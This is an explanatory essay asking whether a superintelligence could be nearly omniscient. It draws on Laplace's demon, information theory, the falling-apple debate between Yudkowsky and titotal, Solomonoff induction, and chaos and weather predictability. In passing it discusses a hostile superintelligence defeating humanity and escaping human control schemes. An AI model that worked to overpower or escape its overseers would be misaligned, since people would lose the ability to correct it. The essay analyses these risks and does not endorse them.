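# Would a Superintelligence Be Nearly Omniscient? Knowing Outcomes, Knowing Mechanisms, and Human Control

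## What near-omniscience would mean, and three things one can know about a process

In writing about AI risk, a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Many discussions of what such a system could do also assume, though few writers say so outright, that it would foresee almost everything, including whatever people might try to stop it. Near-omniscience, in this sense, means being able to correctly answer almost every question that matters to the system's plans, including questions about the future. Most schemes for keeping a superintelligence under human control are bound to fail if it would be nearly omniscient. Otherwise, the prospects for control depend on what exactly it would know and what people would know about it.

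Heninger and Johnson (2023) wrote *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They observed that people often assume a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded", and argued that it would not be. This assumption can influence people more than their own estimates justify. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) recalled that the sudden arrival of an all-powerful machine had dominated his thinking, even though he would have put its probability at much less than one half if asked.

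### Laplace's intelligence

The idea that a great enough intellect could know the future is much older than computers. Cicero wrote in 44 BC that a mortal who could observe how all causes connect would know everything to come, because time only unwinds, like a rope, what was there from the start (quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Laplace's Demon*). The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the idea its modern form in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that at one instant knows all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and that can also analyse all these data. For this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Later writers called it Laplace's Demon.

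Laplace based the idea on the principle that everything has a cause, including human choices. His evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same body and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted this prediction as a success. He thought that a molecule of vapour moves as regularly as a planet, and that the two seem different only because of human ignorance.

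Laplace wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence, and most of his essay concerns probability, the tool for reasoning in ignorance. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), therefore calls the demon a straw man and thinks that Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* may have spread a misunderstanding of it. Lawrence is right about the essay's purpose, but perhaps he dismisses the demon too quickly, because Laplace did believe that such an intelligence could calculate the world.

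*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) divides the demon's power to forecast into three abilities. Let x₀ be the present state of a system and φₜ the rule that carries any state forward by a time t, so that a forecast is the calculation y = φₜ(x₀). Observational omniscience is the ability to determine the true x₀. Dynamical omniscience is the ability to write down the true rule φₜ. Computational omniscience is the ability to carry out the calculation for any state and any time, arbitrarily fast. The paper also describes two apprentices who can compute without limit but lack at least one of the other abilities. The Senior Apprentice has the true rule but only blurred observations. The Freshman also has blurred observations, and his rule is slightly wrong.

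Greater intelligence would improve these abilities unequally. It helps most directly with calculation. It also helps in finding the laws, since a better reasoner can infer more from the same experiments. It helps least with knowing the present state of things, which a person or instrument has to measure.

Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or an arbitrarily large amount of compute, memory and bandwidth, while still obeying the physical laws of our universe. Laplace's demon is given a perfect description of the world, but a superintelligence has to measure the world with instruments of finite precision and rely on theories that are known to hold only where someone has tested them. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, so even a superintelligence could not predict part of the future.

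Their definition is deliberately extreme, well beyond "much better than the best humans", which makes it useful for arguing that something is impossible. If a reasoner with unlimited compute cannot do something, no weaker system can either. But a task that is possible for such a reasoner may still be far beyond any machine that anyone builds.

Heninger and Johnson also call the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance "headroom". Tic-tac-toe has almost none, because people already play it nearly perfectly. A task can also have little headroom because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, and they argue that some kinds of forecasting are like this. They accept that many other tasks have ample headroom.

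### Three readings of the claim

The claim that a superintelligence would know practically everything may mean several things. Literal omniscience would be knowledge of every past and future fact, like the demon's. It is hard to defend for any physical machine.

To be nearly omniscient, a system needs to know only the facts that make a difference to its plans. A system trying to corner a market doesn't need to know the position of each air molecule in the exchange. But it may well need to know how regulators will respond in six months, which may be no easier to find out than the molecules' positions. How much a system must know to be nearly omniscient therefore depends on its plans.

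The claim may also be only comparative, meaning that the system knows more than people do, by enough to prevail over them where their aims conflict. This would be a decisive advantage, and it requires neither literal omniscience nor near-omniscience. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), offers two examples that show why, although it uses them for another purpose. The chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, without having examined every possible game. The investor Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years from Bank of America by judging that one company better than the market did, though the market remained the better guide to most others. An edge on the few questions that decide a contest can be enough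 to win it. The claim that such an edge would suffice against humanity as a whole is much larger and needs its own argument.

A limit on prediction can rule out near-omniscience without ruling out a decisive advantage. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of an AI that destroys humanity. He argues that the scenario depends on an agent rapidly improving its predictions by modifying itself, and that a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent shows important limits on how far it can do so. These limits are evidence against a quick rise to near-omniscience, but they count against a decisive advantage only if they stop a system before it predicts well enough to prevail. A limit on self-improvement does not establish how good those predictions would have to be. Heninger and Johnson come closer to the comparative claim when they suggest that some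 important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in principle, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder for any intellect.

Omniscience is also used as a hypothetical for testing AI designs. In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a designer supposes that an AI suddenly knew all facts and could bring about any outcome directly, then considers whether its code would lead to harm. If it would, only the AI's limited knowledge and power had been preventing that harm. The test doesn't assume that any machine will ever know everything, so evidence against omniscience doesn't weaken it.

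### Probability and bits

Most knowledge lies somewhere between certainty and ignorance, so comparing what a person and a machine know requires a way to measure partial knowledge. Laplace supplied part of this measure by treating probability as relative partly to what someone knows and partly to what they do not know. In modern terms, it is a degree of belief. He imagines three urns, A, B and C, one of which holds only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who knows nothing more should give a probability of one third that a ball drawn from C will be black. If they learn that A holds white balls, they should raise it to one half, and if they then learn the same of B, they can be certain, even though the contents of C have not changed.

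A bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Finding one card among eight equally likely ones takes three bits, or three yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining cards. Twenty such questions are enough to find one possibility among about a million. In general, the uncertainty among N equally likely possibilities is log₂ N bits. For Laplace's urns, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The news about A reduces it to one bit, and the news about B reduces it to zero.

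Bits can also be used to score forecasts. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever then happened. A forecaster who thinks rain is 80% likely does best to exaggerate, because announcing 100% earns 0.8 on average, while announcing 80% earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* works through a case with these odds but gives 0.64 because it omits the last term. The conclusion is the same.) Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. Announcing 80% now loses about 0.72 bits per question on average, while announcing 100% loses an infinite amount the first time it stays dry.

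Such a score makes near-omniscience measurable, at least in principle. A nearly omniscient forecaster would lose close to zero bits on almost every question that matters to its plans. The honest 80% forecast may be the best the evidence allows and still fall well short of that standard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two good predictors who start from the same information will tend towards the same predictions. So a superintelligence that knew only what Laplace's observer knows at the start would also have to assign a probability of one third.

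### Outcome, route and mechanism

A forecast can be very good about one aspect of a process and worthless about another. An ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water will melt, and that end state is the outcome. The route is the particular sequence of steps that leads there, in this case the path of every molecule, and nobody can predict it. The mechanism is the causal structure that explains why such steps lead to that outcome, and what would happen if someone changed something. Here it is the flow of heat from the water into the ice. Yudkowsky and Soares use the ice cube in their book to argue that some facts about the future are easy to predict even when the details are not. Quirk quotes the passage in his review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*

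Physicists have terms for the gap between outcome and route. Course notes from the University of Illinois, *Entropy, microstates, macrostates, and the second law*, distinguish a system's macrostate (its volume, temperature, energy and number of particles) from its microstate (the position and velocity of every particle). Entropy measures the information one loses by describing only the macrostate. The formula is S = k ln Ω, where Ω is the number of microstates that fit the macrostate and k is Boltzmann's constant.

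We can measure this in bits. Melting ice absorbs 334 kilojoules per kilogram, according to the school physics text TEKS Guide, so a 20-gram cube at 0 °C takes in about 6.7 kilojoules as it melts. Dividing by the temperature, 273 kelvin, gives an entropy increase of about 24 joules per kelvin, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ bits. An observer who watches the cube melt is missing that much more information about its molecules at the end than at the beginning, though the observer's uncertainty about whether it would melt was always a tiny fraction of one bit.

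The mechanism has two layers. At the molecular level, UCF Pressbooks' *Phase Change and Latent Heat* explains that melting takes energy because the bonds holding the solid together have to break. The underlying layer is the second law of thermodynamics, under which heat flows from hot to cold. A companion chapter, *Statistical Interpretation of Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, points out that the law as physicists usually state it describes what happens but not why. Heat flows this way because disordered arrangements are overwhelmingly more probable than ordered ones.

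Knowing the mechanism helps when circumstances change. A glass holding 250 grams of water at 80 °C can release about 84 kilojoules before it cools to freezing point, far more than the 20-gram cube needs to melt. A tablespoon of water at the same temperature, about 15 grams, can release only 5 kilojoules, so about a quarter of the cube stays frozen, ignoring any heat from the spoon and the air. Someone who knows only that ice melts in hot water will wrongly expect the whole cube to melt.

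Routes are also hard to predict because the chance of an error grows with each step. Laplace considered a story passed through twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, and found that the probability of the event falls below one eighth. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts each step of a twenty-step process with 90% reliability will predict the whole route correctly only about 12% of the time. The outcome may still be nearly certain if almost all routes lead to it. But if a plan works only when every step goes as predicted, the 12% applies to the outcome too.

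### Two directions of prediction

An AI system may predict the world and the people in it, and people may also predict the AI system. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* is about predicting someone more capable than oneself. He cannot predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves, but he expects Kasparov to win because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and believes he is able to. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict the turns, but he knows the car will end up at the airport.

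Writers often confuse whether people could predict a superintelligence with whether it could predict them. They start from the idea that a superintelligence would do things people cannot anticipate, and conclude that it would anticipate whatever people do. Neither claim implies the other. Gamblers cannot predict a fair slot machine, for example, even though the machine has no ability to predict anything. A more comforting version of this mistake is to conclude that people could foresee a superintelligence's actions because there is something it could not forecast, such as next month's weather.

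People disagree about how much humans could foresee. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses chess to argue that they could foresee a fair amount. Chess programs rediscovered many of the openings that humans play, and they pursue familiar aims, such as control of the centre and a safe king, more effectively and consistently than people do. The post argues that a superhuman AI's advice on how to make more paperclips would likewise not be "unrecognizable magic". Yudkowsky and Soares, as Quirk reports them, expect a hostile superintelligence to use technology that people did not think possible. They think it is easy to predict that it could win but hard to predict exactly how. The disagreement is largely about whether people could foresee the method, and chess may be a favourable example for the post's view because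 the rules limit play to moves that both sides already know.

In chess, everyone also knows what the program is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky's confidence about Kasparov likewise rested on knowing his goal, and people might not know a superintelligence's goal. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that good predictors converge because there is one reality to check them against, whereas two equally skilled generals may fight for opposite ends. People can therefore be fairly sure that a superintelligence would not expect a plaid sky, but they have no comparable basis for saying what it would try to bring about. Quirk, going through the book's easy calls, agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to.

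## How much can be inferred from limited data

A superintelligence would have to measure the world like anyone else, but it might learn far more than people do from each measurement. Yudkowsky argued in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), that it would. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star every second, and people record the changes as a string of bits.

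Nobody knows who sent the message or in what format, so people have to work from its regularities. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, which suggests that 32 bits form a unit and that the message is not compressed. After 16,384 bits, or 512 units, the message begins to roughly repeat itself, as a picture does when a new row starts. People first guess that the four 8-bit numbers in each unit are colours, but neighbouring units resemble each other more along a row than between rows, which would be odd in an ordinary picture. The stars stop transmitting after a month and a half, having sent 256 rows, or about 4.2 million bits.

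Two theories survive years of analysis. In one, the picture is a projection of objects in a space with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories fitted to the data after the fact, teachers show new students only the first 32 rows and check how well their models predict the other 224. A second picture arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits show that it is consistent with small movements in the five-dimensional space but with none of the leading automaton theories. The third picture reveals accelerations, which lead to a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

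Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He says the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the superintelligence would be directly considering it.

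Two frames of a falling apple give only its speed, so a third is needed to show whether that speed has changed. At 30 frames per second, the apple moves about 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first, which a webcam could easily detect.

### The limit on learning from data

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner learns. For a hypothesis h and data D, it is

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

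P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data, and P(D | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) cancels out in a comparison of two hypotheses, so only the ratio of their P(D | h) values can change the odds between them. If Newton's and Einstein's theories make the same frames equally probable, someone who initially thinks Newton's theory is a hundred times as probable as Einstein's will still think so after seeing three frames or three million.

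It takes log₂ N bits to single out one of N equally likely hypotheses. The number of those bits that a reasoner can expect to get from the data is the mutual information of hypothesis and data, I(h; D) = H(h) − H(h | D), where H(h) is the uncertainty about the hypothesis before seeing the data and H(h | D) is the average uncertainty left afterward. Mutual information also equals H(D) − H(D | h), so it cannot exceed H(D), the information in the data.

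Yudkowsky accepts this limit, saying that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. A single bit can occasionally rule out more, but this is rare. For example, an alarm with a 1 in 1,024 chance of sounding gives ten bits of information if it sounds, but only about 0.011 bits on average.

His point is that the limit is very high. If a program of one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, is enough to state the laws of physics, the picture in the story holds 512 times as many bits as that program. Counting bits therefore cannot refute the claim about the apple. Whether the claim is true depends almost entirely on how many of the bits help to distinguish between theories.

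The standard model of an ideal reasoner is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every computable hypothesis about where a string of bits comes from, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates by Bayes' rule. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, restates Solomonoff's later result about how quickly such a predictor learns:

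Σₖ E[(ξₖ − μₖ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

Here μ is the process that generates the bits, and μₖ is the probability it gives to the k-th bit being 1, given the bits before it. The ideal predictor, which is not given μ, instead assigns the probability ξₖ. E is the average over the strings the process might produce, and Σₖ adds up the squared errors over all bits, however many there are. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. The result holds up to a constant that does not depend on μ.

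For a process with an 8,192-bit program, ignoring the constant, the squared errors add up to at most about 2,840, even over an infinite string. If the process is deterministic, a related bound in Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) limits the total probability that the predictor ever assigns to wrong bits to about 5,700. So after a few thousand mistakes, the predictor has essentially learned the process.

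This result is remarkable, but it has limits. K(μ) covers everything that shapes the data, which for a webcam video includes the lens, the lighting, the apple and the breeze as well as the laws of gravity. The bound applies only to predicting more of the same string. A predictor can do that well while remaining uncertain about the result of an experiment nobody has run, much as some AI models predict orbits without having learned Newton's law. If the process involves chance, the predictor learns the right odds but cannot predict each result.

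No machine can implement this predictor, because it is uncomputable. It would have to consider every possible program, including those that run forever without producing another bit, and no general method can identify all the programs that do this. Yudkowsky himself would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never use its data with close to full efficiency.

Data can also contain an answer that is very hard to extract. *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, a puzzle on the forum LessWrong, asked readers to find the short program that had generated a file. An earlier puzzle had been too easy because each number in its file depended in a simple way on two earlier ones. The new program was about as short but took nearly ten minutes to run, and the puzzle's author expected nobody to find it. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at such puzzles, but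 the bound counts only errors, not the computing time needed to avoid them.

### Testing the claim about the apple

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal wrote the most detailed reply to Yudkowsky, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He grants that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. For example, if the apple turns slightly between two frames, the way its markings shift would suggest a solid object in three dimensions. But learning slows quickly, because each frame largely repeats the ones before it. Even when measurements are independent, it takes four times as many measurements to halve the error. A million times as much data about the apple's acceleration therefore adds only about ten bits of precision.

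Many other theories would fit the video just as well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. A reasoner that prefers simple theories has little reason to favour this one, and it cannot tell from the video whether gravity weakens with the square of the distance or in some other way.

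Two apples falling side by side do not visibly attract each other, which might seem to count against Newton. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, and gives both the force between them and their acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹² in standard units. His force is close to the correct 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, but he forgot to divide it by the mass to get the acceleration, which is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, more than ten times his figure. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours rather than the five days he gives, and each would move 1.3 nanometres in the first ten seconds rather than his tenth of a nanometre.

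His conclusion still easily holds after the correction. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Now suppose there is no wind, and a camera measures the gap between the apples with a random error σ of a tenth of a millimetre. During a one-second fall, the attraction narrows the gap by δ = 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. The expected evidence for the attraction is δ² / (2σ² ln 2) bits per fall, so one bit would take about 20 trillion falls, or roughly 600,000 years at one fall per second. If the apples also disturb the air in a way that always draws them slightly together, no number of falls would be enough to distinguish that effect from the attraction.

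Physicists solved this problem by isolating the variable they cared about. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory using a very heavy ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts, an experiment that, as titotal notes, nobody runs by accident.

The video would be even less use for choosing between Newton and Einstein. Near the Earth's surface, their theories differ by less than one part in a billion, or about three nanometres in a five-metre fall. An observer who did not already know the Earth's mass would mistake the difference for slightly stronger or weaker gravity. The evidence that separated the theories came from astronomical observations, which a webcam pointed at an apple would not capture. titotal says that Mercury's orbit shifts by 38 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, which was the astronomer Urbain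 Le Verrier's estimate in 1859. The modern figure is 43 arcseconds, or about a hundredth of a degree.

How much of Yudkowsky's claim this refutes depends on how one reads it. titotal takes it to mean that the system would think general relativity fairly probable, and he is right that the frames could not justify that. But Yudkowsky says only that the system would be considering the theory. That is almost trivially true of Solomonoff's predictor, which gives every computable theory some weight before it receives any frames. One of titotal's rival theories, that the camera is on a steadily accelerating spaceship, is also close to the idea Einstein started from. A superintelligence might well think of general relativity while watching an apple, but it could not learn from the apple that the theory is true.

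### How much evidence Einstein had

Einstein's work is perhaps the best evidence that a great mind can infer a lot from little data. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Newton's theory was not in crisis when Einstein set out to replace it. Its only known failure was in explaining Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A program that only looked for errors to correct would therefore have found almost none. Einstein started instead, in 1907, from the idea that acceleration mimics gravity.

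*Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) gives data a larger role and says that discrepancies astronomers found in the 1800s led directly to general relativity. That claim fits poorly with Zahavy's chronology for 1907, but Mercury's orbit did matter later. By the summer of 1915, Einstein knew that his draft theory predicted the orbit incorrectly, and that November he found that his new equations matched it.

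Einstein also had far more evidence than a falling apple. Loránd Eötvös had shown to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had found that the Earth's motion does not change the speed of light. Such results even affected which theories seemed plausible. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) calculates how well general relativity fitted established physics before its decisive tests. The theory would have looked very unlikely given the physics of 1900, but it looked good given special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

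Sometimes finding an error requires more accurate data. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recounts that Johannes Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from twenty years of Tycho Brahe's observations. He gave up an otherwise good model because it missed Tycho's positions for Mars by eight arcminutes. Older observations were accurate only to about ten arcminutes, so no reasoner could have found the mistake from them.

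AI researchers have begun to repeat the experiment with machines. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. Zhang Jiaxin describes some early attempts in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI Achieve 'Einstein-Style' Scientific Breakthroughs?", 2026). One model trained on text from before 1900 mostly failed, though it did produce the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Einstein managed with the evidence of his time, so such failures show the weakness of a particular model rather than a limit on what anyone could infer. Successes can also mislead, because later knowledge can leak into the training text. One model whose training text was supposed to end in 1930 could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

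### Better algorithms or better data

Benthall makes a more general argument that data limit prediction. He starts from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. If a system devotes a fixed share of its intelligence to improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead rises linearly with intelligence, growth settles to a constant rate and there is no intelligence explosion.

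Benthall then considers how a Bayesian agent could improve its predictions. Once it applies Bayes' rule perfectly and as fast as its hardware allows, it cannot improve that step further. It also cannot intelligently improve its prior, which by definition is whatever it believed before seeing the data. It can still get better data, on which he sets no upper limit. But the data have to come from the outside world, and a biased sample can make its predictions worse. He concludes that better algorithms alone would have a limited effect.

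The argument establishes that there is a limit to what can be inferred from given data, but not that existing minds are near it. Benthall's ideal agent has worked out everything its data imply, which no real reasoner has done. Le Verrier published Mercury's anomaly in 1859, but it became strong evidence for a new theory of gravity only in 1915, when Einstein had a theory that explained it. The decisive step was better thinking about a 56-year-old measurement. Existing scientific records may contain many more results whose implications no one has worked out, and a superintelligence could find them without collecting new data.

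A real system would also have far more than three frames. It could draw on centuries of scientific papers and large archives of measurements, and titotal agrees that it would be far less constrained than his example. It could run experiments too. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that researchers are developing AI-controlled robots to build and carry out physics experiments.

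AI systems can already design useful experiments in simulated settings. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funder ARIA built five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. An AI agent had up to 24 hours to discover the rules using three to six simulated instruments. In the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world. Neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five in physics, ecology or genetics. ARIA did not penalise wrong rules, and simulated instruments respond much faster than most real ones. Still, the agents learned things they could not have inferred from their training data alone.

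Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments a system needs. Testing a million equally likely theories one at a time takes about half a million experiments on average, but twenty are enough if each rules out half of the remaining theories. No reasoner, however intelligent, can expect to find the right theory with ten such experiments. Intelligence also cannot make every experiment quick. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, a superintelligence might predict them from its knowledge of chemistry and biology. But if that knowledge leaves two possibilities open, it has to wait or find another measurement that distinguishes them.

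The same applies to questions about people. A system might infer a great deal about a government's plans from public records. But if those records fit two decisions equally well, even the best possible forecaster could not tell from them which one ministers made in a private meeting, and would sometimes be wrong. The system could still look for a plan that works in either case, or obtain the minutes of the meeting.

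## Chaotic systems: how far ahead they can be predicted, and how they can be steered

In a chaotic system, a small error in the data about the current state grows exponentially over the course of a forecast, so a difference too small to notice today can determine what happens later. This is true even when the system follows fixed rules that the forecaster knows perfectly.

Suppose a forecaster's initial error is ε₀. After a time t, it has grown to about

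ε(t) = ε₀ × e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how quickly the system amplifies errors. If the largest error the forecaster can tolerate is Δ, the forecast becomes useless when ε(t) reaches Δ. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / ε₀).

The prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so measuring k times more accurately extends it by only (ln k)/λ. If errors double every day, halving the initial error adds one day, and reducing it a thousandfold adds about ten. Halving a random error takes four times as many measurements, so gaining those ten days by repetition alone would take about a million times as many.

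A superintelligence could build better instruments and correct mistakes in the rule it uses to forecast, but it could not change λ by observation alone, because λ is a property of the system.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly a small error grows as a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres and is at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. If the line of the ball's path passes a distance b from the centre of a disk, the ball strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second ball whose path differs by a tiny distance db strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db / (R cos θ). Each ball leaves at the angle at which it arrived, so their directions now differ by 2dθ. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never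 more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5.

An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, therefore grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸, in 12 bounces, reaching 2.4 centimetres. One ball could then hit the middle of a disk while the other misses it. Measuring a million times more accurately would extend the prediction by ln(10⁶) / ln 5 ≈ 8.6 bounces.

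Heninger overstates the limit when he says that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. He argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to fix the ball's position more finely than an atom's width. But the principle limits only the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, and a steel ball is heavy enough for both its position and its velocity to be very well defined. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the principle allows an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would give about 22 bounces. The jitter of warm atoms in the ball and disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner. Heninger's main point still holds, because making the error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

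Outside influences also limit the forecast. The essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) describes the physicist Michael Berry's calculation for a box of gas. A forecaster who leaves out the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe can't predict the molecules' paths beyond about 50 collisions. For ideal billiard balls, leaving out the pull of people standing near the table ruins the forecast after six or seven collisions.

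### How far ahead the weather can be predicted

Meteorologists usually put the limit for weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

The horizon formula would allow a forecast of any length, given good enough measurements. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that this is not true of the atmosphere, because smaller disturbances grow faster. Suppose the first halving of the error extends the forecast by one day, the next by half a day, the one after that by a quarter of a day, and so on. Then even endless halving would extend it by only 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 days. Some researchers call this the "real" butterfly effect. If it governs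 the weather, forecasts have a limit that better instruments cannot extend. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that making today's initial errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other simulations have put the limit at 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI forecasting model trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the estimated state of the atmosphere to bring GraphCast's forecast closer to the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such estimates, and they reduced the forecasts' mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. These forecasts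 were useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33.

The method requires knowing the weather it is supposed to predict, so nobody can use it for a real forecast. The 33 days of skill are also weak evidence of a longer limit, because the starting state was fitted to 32 days of known weather. Forecasts fitted to only the first 14 days stayed more accurate than ordinary forecasts until about day 30. But a forecast made to match the weather on day 14 is much like a new forecast issued that day, so it should stay useful for roughly two more weeks even if the traditional limit is right.

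The adjustments may also have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and made small changes to GraphCast itself. This reduced its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by changing the starting state. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They say the new work "raises uncertainty" about whether their 30-day result shows a longer limit on prediction.

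AI weather models are also a poor test of Lorenz's argument, because they seem to lack the effect he described. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that the models are chaotic but that tiny errors in them don't grow especially fast. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In a version that moves forward one hour at a time, small errors grew much faster, more like those in a physics-based model, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The researchers argue that AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without the rapid error growth that comes with them. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found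 that four newer models, which each produce a range of possible forecasts, also reproduced the rapid early growth poorly, although the study covered only one starting date.

The two-week limit is therefore an estimate, and the true limit may be somewhat longer. A superintelligence might get closer to it than today's forecasters do, but it could not adjust a forecast's starting state to fit weather that hasn't happened yet. Even if the limit were 30 days, it could not predict the date of a storm next season.

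### When averages are predictable

A chaotic system's average behavior can still be easy to predict. For example, one chaotic system repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so even someone who knows the first number to 15 decimal places can predict only about 50 steps. But for almost any starting number, in the long run the numbers average exactly one half and exactly a third of them are below one quarter.

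These averages are predictable because almost every starting point leads to the same long-run pattern. The system soon loses all trace of where it started, which is also why its path is unpredictable. Climate is an example. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

Some forecasts also work months ahead because some parts of the climate system vary slowly. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes an AI model trained on more than 10,000 years of simulated climate. The model forecasts weeks or months ahead in a single step, with skill comparable to that of the European weather centre's system for such forecasts.

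Heninger and Johnson point out that sometimes even the statistics of a chaotic system are unpredictable. The system may be non-stationary, meaning its long-run pattern changes unpredictably. Or it may be multistable, meaning it can settle into any of several patterns depending on how it starts, as a planet might settle into an icy or a mild climate. A forecaster who cannot tell which pattern the system will follow doesn't know the odds either. A superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed, but it could not recover details that chaos has made unpredictable.

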